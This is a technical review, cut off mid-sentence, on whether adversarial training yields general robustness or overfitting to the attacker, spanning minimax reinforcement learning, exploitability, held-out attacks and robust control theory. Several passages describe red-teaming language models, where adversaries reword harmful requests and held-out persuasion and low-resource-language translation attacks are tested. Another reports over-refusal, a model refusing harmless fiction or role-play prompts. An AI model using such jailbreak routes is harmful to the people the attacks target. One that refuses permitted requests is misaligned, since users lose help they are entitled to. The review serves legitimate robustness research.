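# Does training against adversaries produce general robustness or overfitting to the attacker?

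## What adversarial training aims at, and three ways it can fall short

Adversarial training aims to make an AI system or automatic controller, called the agent, more reliable by training it against an adversary that searches for its failures. The adversary is usually a trained program too, and it earns reward when the agent fails. Researchers use the method on simulated robots, where the adversary pushes the robot's body; on driving software, where it controls the surrounding traffic; on programs that play Go; and on language models, where it rewords forbidden requests until the model answers one. Robust control, an older branch of engineering, has the same goal but pursues it by calculation. The engineer specifies a set of possible disturbances and designs a controller for the worst of them.

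Researchers train agents against adversaries in the hope that an agent that withstands a determined opponent will also handle problems nobody foresaw. But the agent may learn only how to beat the opponents it trained against, which is called overfitting to the attacker, or it may become so cautious that it does its ordinary job badly.

### The minimax objective

An agent's policy is a rule that assigns each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. Giving the adversary the negative of the agent's reward makes training a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. A Nash equilibrium of the game is a pair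 of policies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own policy.

In these terms the aim of adversarial training fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(\pi,\nu)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\Pi$ is the set of policies it could adopt. The adversary's policy is $\nu$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker class, meaning everything the adversary may do in training. $R$ is the total reward the agent collects against the adversary, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, including any randomness in the two policies. The inner minimum is the lowest average reward to which any adversary in the class can hold a given agent, and the outer maximum selects the agent for which that minimum is highest. This is minimax training, and the best agent's minimum is the value of the game. *Preference-Guided Adversarial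 Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses the same objective for a self-driving car, with the inner minimum taken over physically plausible behaviour of nearby vehicles.

Much depends on the attacker class, which the designers choose. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) let the adversary add to a simulated robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. Such an adversary can imitate many disturbances, but not a large change in the robot's mass or joint friction. Control engineers make the same choice when they define the uncertainty set, the range of model errors that a controller must tolerate.

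The adversary's strength and reward also matter. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task. Small disturbances also compound in tasks with many steps, so an attack of any one fixed strength tends to be either too destructive or too mild, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The driving paper criticises earlier work that rewarded the adversary only for causing collisions, because a car trained that way can overfit to particular kinds of collision and still run off the road.

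If training finds the policy that solves the formula, the agent's average return is at least the value of the game against every attacker in the class, including those it never faced in training. Testing on examples, however extensive, cannot guarantee this. But training may not reach the solution, the real threat may lie outside the class, and the formula gives no weight to how the agent performs when nobody is attacking it.

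### A robot walking in wind

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. With some invented numbers, their example becomes a game small enough to solve by hand. In this game, the robot has four gaits, and the attacker class contains a north wind, a south wind and no wind.

| Gait | North wind | South wind | Calm air | Worst case |
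|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Brace | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Normal gait | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Training against only a north wind selects the "lean north" gait, which scores 10 in training. The same gait scores 0 in a south wind, even though the attacker class includes south winds. In calm air, the robot keeps pushing against a wind that is no longer there, and Vinitsky and colleagues note that this may make it unstable.

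The minimax choice is "brace", with a worst case of 6.

No random mixture of gaits guarantees the robot more than 6, even though the adversary cannot then match the wind to the gait. Switching evenly between the two leans, for example, averages 5 in either wind but only 4 in calm air, so it guarantees 4. To see why 6 is the limit, suppose the adversary chooses between a north and a south wind by tossing a fair coin. The four gaits then average 5, 5, 6 and 2, and any mixture scores a weighted average of those numbers, which cannot exceed 6. That score is the midpoint between the mixture's scores in a north wind and a south wind, so at least one of those two must be 6 or lower.

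The value of this game is therefore 6, and bracing against the coin-toss wind is an equilibrium, because no gait scores above 6 on average against the coin toss and no wind pushes a braced robot below 6. The adversary has to randomise to hold the robot to 6, which is one reason training against a single fixed adversary can miss the solution.

Bracing scores 4 points lower than the normal gait in calm air, so its value depends on how often wind blows. If wind blows for a fraction $w$ of the time, the normal gait averages $10 - 8w$ and bracing always averages 6, so bracing is better only when wind blows more than half the time. If it blows one day in ten, the normal gait averages 9.2. The minimax objective does not include $w$, so a designer who cares about calm days has to account for them separately. For instance, the robot could brace on three walks out of four and walk normally on the other,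 which lowers the guaranteed average from 6 to 5 and raises the calm-air average from 6 to 7.

### Three failures and the test for each

"Lean north" loses to another adversary of the same class. This failure is measured by exploitability, which *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines from the value of the game minus what the agent gets against its worst opponent. In the wind game, "lean north" has an exploitability of 6, the normal gait 4 and "brace" 0. In large games nobody can compute the worst opponent exactly (one common form of two-player poker has around $10^{160}$ decision points), so Timbers and colleagues train one instead. They freeze the agent, which makes it part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a policy that beats it.

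A fresh attacker is an opponent that researchers train from scratch against the finished, frozen agent. *NashPG* (2025) follows the same practice, using exact calculation for two small poker games and a newly initialised opponent for the larger ones. The opponent needs to be new because the agent has certainly learned to handle an adversary left over from training.

A fresh attacker can prove that a weakness exists, but its failure is much weaker evidence that none does, because it may have searched badly. Its result is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on a poker player that calls every bet, whose true exploitability they could calculate. Their trained opponent found only 69% of it, while a cruder search using a hand-written poker rule of thumb found 99%.

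Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a program's weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, so Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training it takes to find the winning line. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar measure in one of its definitions, under which a Go program is more robust the more computing power it takes to train an adversary to beat it. Another of its definitions requires that the program never make a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid.

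Bracing guarantees 6 in any wind the adversary can send, but the wind game has no column for ice, so its scores imply nothing about how the robot walks on a slippery road. A fresh attacker would not reveal a weakness on ice either, since it can only send wind. Testing for weakness to attacks outside the class requires a held-out attack, a kind that researchers keep out of training and use only at the end. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against an adversary that rewrites harmful requests, then tested it with five families of attack not used in training, ranging from psychological persuasion to translation into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A score for how specific and convincing the harmful answers were fell by 43.2% on average. An average over held-out attacks can, however, hide a family against which training made things worse. On one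 of the two sets of test requests, the translation attacks did somewhat better after training than before, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For language models, the boundary of the class is unclear. An adversary allowed to reword a request in any way could, in principle, have found the persuasion attacks itself. A successful persuasion attack could therefore be counted as outside the class, or as inside it but missed by the adversary's search. In practice, researchers treat a family of attacks as held out when the training adversary was given no examples of it. This is sensible, but it means that a held-out test on a language model partly measures how widely the adversary searched.

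Conservatism means giving up performance in ordinary conditions to guard against threats that are rare or cannot occur, and the test for it is ordinary performance. A language model can take this to an extreme by refusing every prompt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove that at equilibrium between a model and its adversary, the model gives a safe answer to every prompt, as judged by the reward program. If a refusal always earns zero, the model can secure zero by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, with a reward below zero, the adversary would gain by switching to that prompt, so the two policies would not be in equilibrium.

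As the proof makes clear, a model that refuses everything also meets the guarantee. To address this weakness, Liu and colleagues also have the adversary disguise harmless requests as harmful ones, and it scores a win whenever the model refuses one. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal.

How much conservatism a test finds depends on the prompts it uses. The model that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained became safer and still refused none of 100 everyday harmless prompts. But its score on a benchmark of general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50, and it refused more of the harmless requests that involved fiction or role-play.

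Only some of this conservatism is needed for the worst-case guarantee. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to how the drone flies, so always planning for the worst wind may be too cautious. They also note that several policies can share the best worst case but perform differently in other conditions. If the walking robot had a second bracing stance that scored 6, 6 and 8, the minimax objective would rate the two stances as equal. Abate and colleagues propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one that cannot be improved in any condition without doing worse in another. Their rule would select the second stance, which recovers 2 of the 4 points lost in calm air, but the other 2 must be given up to keep the guarantee.

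No single test can tell these failures apart, since a policy of "lean north" also scores badly in calm air, though not because it is too cautious. Pinto and colleagues tested their robots with no disturbance, with a newly trained adversary, and with altered mass and friction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) adds a test with random noise. Robots trained against a single adversary coped fairly well with the noise. The advantage of training against many adversaries showed up when a newly trained adversary chose the disturbances, so random noise is a poor substitute for a new adversary in testing.

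### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theorems from robust control can show that a controller withstands every disturbance in a stated set, including ones nobody simulated, but they don't cover disturbances outside that set. Theorems from game theory address whether training an agent and an adversary against each other reaches the minimax policy in the first place.

In experiments on simulated robots, researchers can change the adversary, the robot's mass and the friction at will, so they can test the same agent for all three failures. They can also compare adversarial training with domain randomization, which varies the physical conditions randomly during training, with no adversary choosing them. These experiments do not show whether the results carry over to real machines.

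In games, researchers can attack a frozen agent, retrain it on the attack, and attack it again to see whether they keep finding weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this with simulated humanoid players. Retraining protected a player against the adversary it had lost to, but repeating the attack method produced a new adversary that beat it. These results are weak evidence about threats other than an opponent playing by the rules of the game.

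Experiments with withheld attacks on image classifiers and language models test whether protection extends to kinds of attack left out of training, but they cover only the kinds that the experimenters thought to withhold. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attack to suit it, are a harder test, because a defence can do well on a fixed list of attacks merely by differing from the systems those attacks were designed for. Records of deployed systems are the only evidence on whether real opponents and conditions resemble those in training. They are also the hardest to interpret, because there is seldom a copy of the system without adversarial training running in the same conditions for comparison.

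## Robust control theory: guarantees that cover every disturbance in a stated set

Control engineers turned to worst-case design in the 1970s, after controllers that were optimal for their models did badly in more realistic tests. The dominant theory then was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which describes a machine by its state, a list of quantities such as positions and speeds. It assumes that the state changes as a linear function of its current value, the control input and random noise. The designer assigns weights to the squares of the errors and of the control effort, and the theory shows how to build the controller that makes the weighted sum as small as possible on average.

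Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also disappointed its engineers. Safonov and Fan argue that the designers in both cases gave too little attention to stability margins, which measure how wrong a model can be before the controlled machine becomes unstable.

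A system is stable if its state settles back after a disturbance instead of growing without limit. The gain margin is the range of factors by which an actuator can be stronger or weaker than modelled before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the system can tolerate before becoming unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle.

### Margins that vanish when the state must be estimated

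If sensors measure the whole state, the optimal controller is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the state by fixed numbers called gains. Safonov and Fan credit P. K. Wong with proving in 1975 that an LQR tolerates a 50% loss of strength in every control channel at once, or any increase. A year later, Safonov and Michael Athans proved that it also has a phase margin of 60 degrees.

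Aircraft designers still value this guarantee. In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, a 2026 study of aircraft control, a rival design method achieved margins as large as the regulator's on the aircraft model tested. The regulator's advantage is that a theorem guarantees its margins at every flight condition a production design covers.

However, few machines have sensors that measure their whole state, so LQG control adds a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the machine and corrects it with each measurement. The regulator then acts on the filter's estimate. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the margins are no longer guaranteed when the regulator relies on this estimate.

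The counterexample has two state variables, one control $u$ and one measurement $y$. A dot marks a rate of change:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w,\qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w,\qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $w$ is random noise of intensity $\sigma$ that disturbs the state, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The penalty at each moment is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a larger $q$ penalizes errors more relative to control effort. The optimal controller applies $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where the hats mark estimates and $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The filter corrects both estimates by $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the gap between the actual and predicted measurements.

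Now suppose that the actuator delivers $m$ times the force the model assumes, and the filter does not know it. The system's stability depends on a polynomial of degree four, and every coefficient has to be positive. Two of the coefficients contain $m$:

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+(1-m)df$$

The one on the right turns negative once $m$ exceeds $1 + 1/(df)$. The one on the left turns negative once $m$ falls below $1-(d+f-4)/(2df)$. As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, $f$ and $d$ grow with them, and both limits close in on 1. The full stability test for the polynomial gives these ranges:

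| Design weights | Stable values of $m$, state measured | Stable values of $m$, state estimated |
|---|---|---|
| $q=\sigma=1$ | above 0.472 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| $q=\sigma=10{,}000$ | above 0.020 | 0.9905 to 1.0001 |

In the second row, an actuator about 0.01% stronger than its model makes the machine unstable. The filter uses the modelled strength to predict the effect of each control action, and the constant term of the polynomial multiplies any error in that strength by both gains. Assuming more noise and penalizing control effort less destroys the margins in this example, although Doyle adds that designers often used either change as a rule of thumb for making a system less sensitive.

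Digital controllers, which act at fixed intervals, have the same problem. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example, with a gain margin from 0.9802 to 1.0007, as a warning for reinforcement learning. A learner that perfectly minimised the same average cost would arrive at the same fragile controller. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) shows that discrete-time controllers have no uniform guaranteed margin, even when they measure the whole state.

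*Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports similar trouble in a practical problem, designing controllers for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin. Adding a worst-case bound to the design improved the margins.

According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample prompted much research in the 1980s on restoring the regulator's margins. Doyle (1996) writes in *Robust and optimal control* that the original guarantees have no practical value. The alternative to restoring the margins was to include the model error in the design problem from the start.

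### Worst-case gain and H-infinity control

Let $w$ now stand for any disturbance, random or not, and let $z$ collect the signals that the designer wants to keep small, such as position error and control effort. The size of a signal is the square root of its energy:

$$\|w\| = \sqrt{\int_0^\infty |w(t)|^2\,dt}$$

For a stable system that starts at rest, the worst-case gain $g$ is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size:

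$$g = \sup_{0<\|w\|<\infty}\frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|}$$

H-infinity control means designing a controller that keeps $g$ at or below a chosen bound $\gamma$. The name comes from a space of functions that the mathematician G. H. Hardy introduced. In *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, Kwakernaak (1993) dates the field to a 1979 conference paper by the engineer George Zames.

Scherer explains in *Theory of Robust Control* that a linear system's worst-case gain equals the peak of its frequency response. With a single disturbance and a single output, that peak is the amplification of a sine wave at the frequency the system amplifies most. A calculation over frequencies therefore bounds the response to every disturbance of finite energy, without testing the infinitely many possible disturbances one by one.

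Designers weight the frequencies before they minimise the peak. Kwakernaak points out that the unweighted peak is a poor design target because a feedback system cannot suppress disturbances at very high frequencies, and the peak doesn't show how well the system suppresses slow disturbances, which matter most for performance. By choosing the weights, the engineer decides which disturbances and errors count as large.

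Ordinary noise spreads over many frequencies instead of concentrating at the worst one, so a worst-case model may seem wrong for it. Doyle, looking back in 1996, agreed. Engineers accepted the mismatch because the same number that measures how much a system amplifies noise also measures how much model error it can tolerate.

### The game between controller and disturbance

In the 1960s, researchers tried to use game theory to design controllers for the worst case. They found no general method because the theory of games played over time was not yet developed enough, as Başar and Bernhard explain in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (2008). Safonov and Fan note that Mageirou and Ho developed a game-theoretic solution in 1977 and that others rediscovered it ten years later.

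The game follows from the definition of gain. Keeping the gain at or below $\gamma$ means that $\|z\|^2 \le \gamma^2\|w\|^2$ for every disturbance, or equivalently that

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(|z|^2 - \gamma^2|w|^2\right)dt \le 0$$

The controller chooses $u$ to make $J$ small, and an adversary chooses the disturbance $w$ to make it large. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, states that a controller can hold the gain to $\gamma$ if and only if the value of this game is at most zero. The adversary may use a disturbance of any finite energy, but each unit of energy subtracts $\gamma^2$ from $J$. A lower $\gamma$ reduces this penalty, which strengthens the adversary.

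A system with a single state variable is simple enough to solve by hand:

$$\dot x = x + u + w,\qquad z = (x,u)$$

Without control, any deviation $x$ grows exponentially, as the tilt of a balanced pole does when it starts to fall. Let $k = 1 - 1/\gamma^2$ and choose $K$ so that $kK^2 = 2K + 1$. Then the following identity holds at every moment:

$$x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2+\frac{d}{dt}\left(Kx^2\right) = (u+Kx)^2-\gamma^2\left(w-\frac{K}{\gamma^2}x\right)^2$$

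To check it, replace the derivative by $2Kx(x+u+w)$ and multiply out. Integrating from a starting state $x_0$, for any play in which $x$ dies away, gives

$$J = Kx_0^2 + \int_0^\infty (u+Kx)^2\,dt - \gamma^2\int_0^\infty\left(w-\frac{K}{\gamma^2}x\right)^2dt$$

The control $u=-Kx$ makes the first integral zero. The second integral can only reduce $J$, so no disturbance can raise $J$ above $Kx_0^2$. The adversary reaches this bound with $w = Kx/\gamma^2$, which pushes the state away from zero in proportion to its distance from zero. If the system starts at rest, $x_0=0$, so $J$ is at most zero and the gain is at most $\gamma$.

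Solving the quadratic gives $K = (1+\sqrt{1+k})/k$. The other root is negative and would make the controller push the wrong way. A solution exists only for $\gamma$ above 1, and no controller with finite gain can achieve a bound of 1 or less. Scherer makes the same argument with matrices for systems with many state variables. The quadratic then becomes a Riccati equation, a standard type that software can solve.

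The identity holds for every $w$, so the bound covers gusts, vibrations and an intelligent opponent who watches the state and responds.

The game also needs Scherer's requirement that the controller stabilise the state. If $\gamma=\sqrt2$, the adversary is frozen at its best strategy and the controller does nothing, $x$ and $w$ both grow without limit. The penalty on $w$ counts in the controller's favour, so $J$ falls towards minus infinity. Without the stability requirement, an agent that learned against this frozen adversary with $J$ as its only objective could therefore score arbitrarily well by letting the system become unstable.

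If the controller cannot measure the whole state, Bernhard's solution adds a second Riccati equation, for the estimator, and a condition that links the two equations. The estimator then tracks a worst-case state instead of the average state a Kalman filter would track. The designer can use this solution to find what bound a particular system can meet, but it does not restore a universal margin, since some systems allow only a large $\gamma$.

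### The small-gain theorem

So far the adversary has been an outside force. A wrong model can be treated in the same way, because the difference between the real machine and the model acts like a disturbance that depends on what the machine is doing. Write it as $w = \Delta(z)$, where $\Delta$ is the model error, and suppose that its own worst-case gain is at most $r$. The disturbance now produces $z$, and $z$ in turn produces more disturbance. The small-gain theorem states that this loop is stable whenever

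$$g\,r < 1$$

The proof takes two inequalities. Add an outside disturbance $e$, so that $w = e + \Delta(z)$. The size of $z$ is at most $g$ times the size of $w$, and the size of $w$ is at most $\|e\| + r\|z\|$. Therefore

$$\|z\| \le g\|e\| + g\,r\|z\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|z\| \le \frac{g}{1-g\,r}\,\|e\|$$

Both inequalities hold over any finite stretch of time, so the argument does not assume that $z$ stays finite. If each trip around the loop shrinks the signal, the contributions from all the trips add up to a finite total.

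The proof uses only the size of the model error, so one bound covers every error below a given size, including errors that nobody has simulated or thought of. The error can be an actuator that weakens with age, a vibration the model omits, or friction that changes from minute to minute. Zames (1966) developed the underlying theory in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, without assuming that the system is linear or unchanging.

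The bound is also exact for the full set of errors below a given size. Scherer proves that if $g$ exceeds $1/r$, some linear error smaller than $r$ breaks the stability condition. Scherer constructs this error at a frequency where the gain is too high, so that it returns the signal with exactly the strength and timing needed to sustain it. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves corresponding results for errors that are nonlinear or change with time. Doyle regards the proof that the bound is necessary as what robust control added to the small-gain methods of the 1960s. The bound can still be too cautious for a particular machine, because the set may contain errors that cannot occur in that machine.

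### What the adversary buys in the scalar system

For the scalar system with $u=-Kx$, the worst-case gain is $\sqrt{1+K^2}/(K-1)$, and its reciprocal is the certified size of model error. The cost of returning from $x=1$ to zero with no disturbance is $(1+K^2)/(2(K-1))$. Four designs compare as follows:

| Design bound $\gamma$ | $K$ | Worst-case gain | Undisturbed cost from $x=1$ | Certified size of model error |
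|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no adversary) | 2.414 | 1.848 | 2.414 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 3.097 | 1.552 | 2.525 | 0.644 |
| $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$ | 4.449 | 1.322 | 3.015 | 0.756 |
| 1.1 | 12.004 | 1.095 | 6.593 | 0.914 |

The first row shows the ordinary regulator. Compared with it, designing for $\gamma=\sqrt2$ raises the certified size by 40% and the undisturbed cost by 25%. Designing for a milder adversary, at $\gamma=2$, raises the certified size by 19% and the cost by 5%. At $\gamma=1.1$ the cost is nearly three times the regulator's. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the cost grows without limit, while the certified size never reaches 1.

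As an example of what the last column means, suppose the real machine obeys $\dot x = (1+a)x + (1+b)u$, while the model has $a=b=0$. The size of this error is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The smallest constant error that stops the ordinary regulator from returning the state to zero is about $a=0.207$ and $b=-0.5$, which has size 0.541, matching the theorem. With this error, the deviation grows 21% faster without control than the model predicts, and the actuator has half its modelled strength. The control then exactly cancels the growth, so the state stays constant. With $K=4.449$, the same machine is stable, and its deviation decays at a rate of about 1.02.

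Robustness also improves performance when the model error is too small to cause instability. For any error up to 0.4, the small-gain inequality limits the gain from outside disturbances to about 7.1 with the ordinary regulator and 2.8 with $K=4.449$.

### What the guarantee needs

The calculation starts from a known model, which can be imperfect as long as it differs from the real machine by less than the certified size. The small-gain theorem converts a limit on model error into a guarantee of stability, but someone has to establish that limit by measurement or from physics. The link between H-infinity control and the game also depends on assumptions about the system. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which applies the idea to quadrotor drones, describes the two solutions as equivalent under special conditions such as linearity.

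The guarantee also holds only for a stated set of errors, and some common ones, such as delay, fall outside the set used here. If the control in the scalar system arrives late, the resulting error in the control signal has a worst-case gain of 2, however short the delay, so none of the certificates in the table covers it. The ordinary regulator stays stable for delays up to 0.52 time units, while the controller with $K=4.449$ becomes unstable beyond 0.31. Training against the stronger adversary, in this case by solving the game, protected the system against one kind of error but made it less tolerant of delay.

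Finally, the guarantee requires solving the game exactly, or at least finding the worst disturbance for the given controller. The controller need not be optimal. The ordinary regulator was not designed against an adversary, but it has a valid certificate of 0.541 because its worst-case gain is known. An incomplete search for the worst disturbance is more dangerous than a suboptimal controller. If a tester tried only sine waves at a frequency of 1.414 radians per time unit, they would measure a gain of 1.307 instead of 1.848 and conclude that the regulator tolerates errors up to 0.765, well above the true limit. A learned adversary that searches badly can mislead a tester in the same way.

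## Robust control in practice: excess caution and failures outside the set

The scalar system with $K=4.449$ is certified against model errors up to size 0.756, but it can tolerate a much larger constant error $a$ in its growth rate. If the real system obeys $\dot x = (1+a)x + u$, the control $u=-Kx$ gives $\dot x = (1+a-K)x$, and the state decays to zero for every $a$ below 3.449, which is more than four times the certified size.

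The gap arises because the certified set also contains actuator errors. The smallest constant error that destabilises this loop combines an actuator that has lost 74% of its strength with a growth rate 17% above the model's. An engineer who knows that the actuator is accurate gains nothing from protection against that combination, and loses ordinary performance by choosing $K$ based on the certificate. Control engineers call this conservatism, and it corresponds to over-refusal in a language model.

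### Narrowing the set with the structured singular value

The small-gain theorem uses only the overall size of the model error. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, its condition is far from necessary when the error consists of separate blocks, each acting in its own part of the machine. The structured singular value, written $\mu$, takes this structure into account. Helmersson, in the lecture notes *Robust Multivariable Control*, defines it by

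$$\frac{1}{\mu(M)} = \min\left\{\bar\sigma(\Delta)\;:\;\Delta \text{ has the stated structure and } \det(I-\Delta M)=0\right\}$$

Here $M$ describes how the rest of the loop responds to the errors at one frequency, and $\bar\sigma(\Delta)$ is the largest factor by which the error $\Delta$ can amplify a signal. When the determinant is zero, a signal can circulate through the loop and the error without dying away. $1/\mu$ is the size of the smallest permitted error that brings the loop to the edge of instability at that frequency. The engineer calculates $\mu$ at every frequency, and the highest value determines how large an error the loop is guaranteed to tolerate.

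In the scalar system, let the growth rate be off by $a$ and the actuator strength by $b$, with each error between $-r$ and $r$. The worst combination is fast growth with a weak actuator, so the loop is stable as long as $1+r < (1-r)K$, or $r < (K-1)/(K+1)$. The tolerance depends on what the engineer knows about the errors:

| Assumption about the errors | Certified limit with $K=4.449$ |
|---|---|
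| One combined error of unknown structure | 0.535 for each of $a$ and $b$ |
| Separate errors in growth rate and actuator | 0.633 for each |
| Error in growth rate only | 3.449 for $a$ |

The figure of 0.535 comes from fitting the largest possible square inside the certified circle of radius 0.756.

Narrowing the set removes protection along with caution. A growth-rate error of 3.4 is harmless if the actuator is exact, but if the actuator is also 2% weak, the loop is unstable. The third row is useful only if there is good reason to trust the actuator.

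Software usually brackets $\mu$ between two bounds. The upper bound comes from rescaling signals. Multiplying the signal that enters an error by some number, and the signal that leaves it by the same number, does not change the error, but it does change the worst-case gain of the rest of the loop. Every choice of scaling gives a valid certificate, so the software looks for the scaling with the lowest gain. If $d$ is the scaling applied to the actuator error, the gain in the scalar system is

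$$\frac{\sqrt{(1+K^2d^2)(1+1/d^2)}}{K-1}$$

With no rescaling ($d=1$), the gain is 1.870, and its reciprocal is the 0.535 in the table. The best choice, $d^2=1/K$, lowers the gain to $(K+1)/(K-1)=1.580$, whose reciprocal is 0.633, so the bound is exact here. It is often inexact in larger problems. Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu prove in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of Scaling* that the bound is guaranteed to be exact only when there are very few blocks, such as three unstructured blocks, or one uncertain parameter and one unstructured block. Helmersson puts the typical gap at 15%.

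The lower bound on $\mu$ comes from finding an actual error that destabilises the loop, which is also what an adversary does. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, reports that the best methods for this search are fast and very accurate on its benchmark problems, but only the upper bound provides a guarantee.

There is probably no fast way to compute the exact value for every problem. Braatz, Young and colleagues prove in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that the problem is NP-hard when some of the errors are real numbers, such as an unknown mass. No known algorithm is therefore fast on every large case, and they conclude that exact methods are probably futile except for small problems. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extends the result to errors that are all complex numbers, the form engineers use for unmodelled dynamics. Describing the errors precisely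 reduces conservatism, but some of it returns because the exact value is hard to compute.

### How much ordinary performance robustness costs

Even with the right set, a controller designed for the worst case performs less well when nothing is attacking it. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) quantified this loss in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. In their problem, the machine receives random noise at every step, plus a push from an adversary that sees the state and the noise so far and has limited average power. They solved this game exactly and found that the best controller is an H-infinity controller whose bound $\gamma$ depends on the adversary's power and on the noise. They then removed the adversary and compared the controller's average cost with that of the ordinary regulator.

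For a mild enough adversary, meaning a large enough $\gamma$, the extra cost lies between two limits:

$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma^2\eta^2}{\gamma^4}\;\le\;\text{extra cost}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu}$$

The noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on other features of the machine. The number $\nu$ measures how well the control can influence the part of the state that is hardest to reach. If $\nu$ is small, the machine is poorly controllable and the performance lost to robustness can be large. The number $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances can excite the machine while the ordinary regulator is running. If $\eta$ is large, the loss has to be large.

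In the scalar system, halving $\gamma$ from 8 to 4 raises the extra cost about sixteenfold, in line with the fourth power, but only from 0.0004 to 0.006, on a base of 2.414. At $\gamma=4$ the certified size of model error is 4.6% above the ordinary regulator's, and the cost is 0.25% higher. The increase in cost is small at first because the ordinary regulator minimizes the cost, so a small change in $K$ hardly affects it. The cost rises steeply near the smallest achievable $\gamma$, where the upper limit no longer applies.

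Lee and colleagues tested the role of controllability on a system with two state variables, where the control moves one variable, which in turn moves the other. As they weakened the link between the variables, the gap between the ordinary and robust controllers widened. They also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the ordinary controller did best and the adversarially robust one did nearly as well. When the average of the noise drifted slowly, without an adversary choosing the drift, the adversarially robust controller beat the ordinary one, a pure H-infinity design and a standard compromise between the two.

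All of this assumes that the controller measures the whole state. A follow-up by the same group, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), derives similar limits for estimating the state from partial measurements. The performance lost in exchange for robustness then depends on how much information the sensors provide about the state. In simulations that combined estimation with control, poor sensing and poor controllability compounded each other. So a designer can predict from a machine's properties where worst-case training will greatly reduce performance, at least if the machine is close to linear and its model is known.

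### Controllers that fail when their own coefficients change

An engineer who designs for errors in the plant (the machine being controlled) may overlook errors in the controller, whose coefficients hardware stores or reproduces with limited precision. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples of controllers, designed by H-infinity, $\mu$ and other optimal methods, that became unstable after minute changes to these coefficients. They added that such controllers usually also have very poor gain and phase margins.

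Their opening example came from a textbook. The plant has the transfer function

$$G(s)=\frac{s-1}{(s-2)(s+1)}$$

which describes its response to signals of complex frequency $s$. The factor $s-2$ in the denominator means that the plant is unstable, with deviations that grow like $e^{2t}$. The factor $s-1$ in the numerator limits what any controller can do about it. The design objective was to maximise the upper gain margin, or how far the plant's gain can safely rise.

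In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio (2007) report that the system with the published controller stayed stable if the gain rose 3.5-fold but became unstable if it fell by 0.08%. They also report that Pertti Mäkilä had found a calculation error in the controller. The corrected controller is still very fragile, since the system becomes unstable if the gain falls by 0.35%.

A simpler controller for the same plant makes the cause visible. Take $k(s+1)/(s-c)$, and let the plant's gain be $m$ times its modelled value. The loop is stable exactly when

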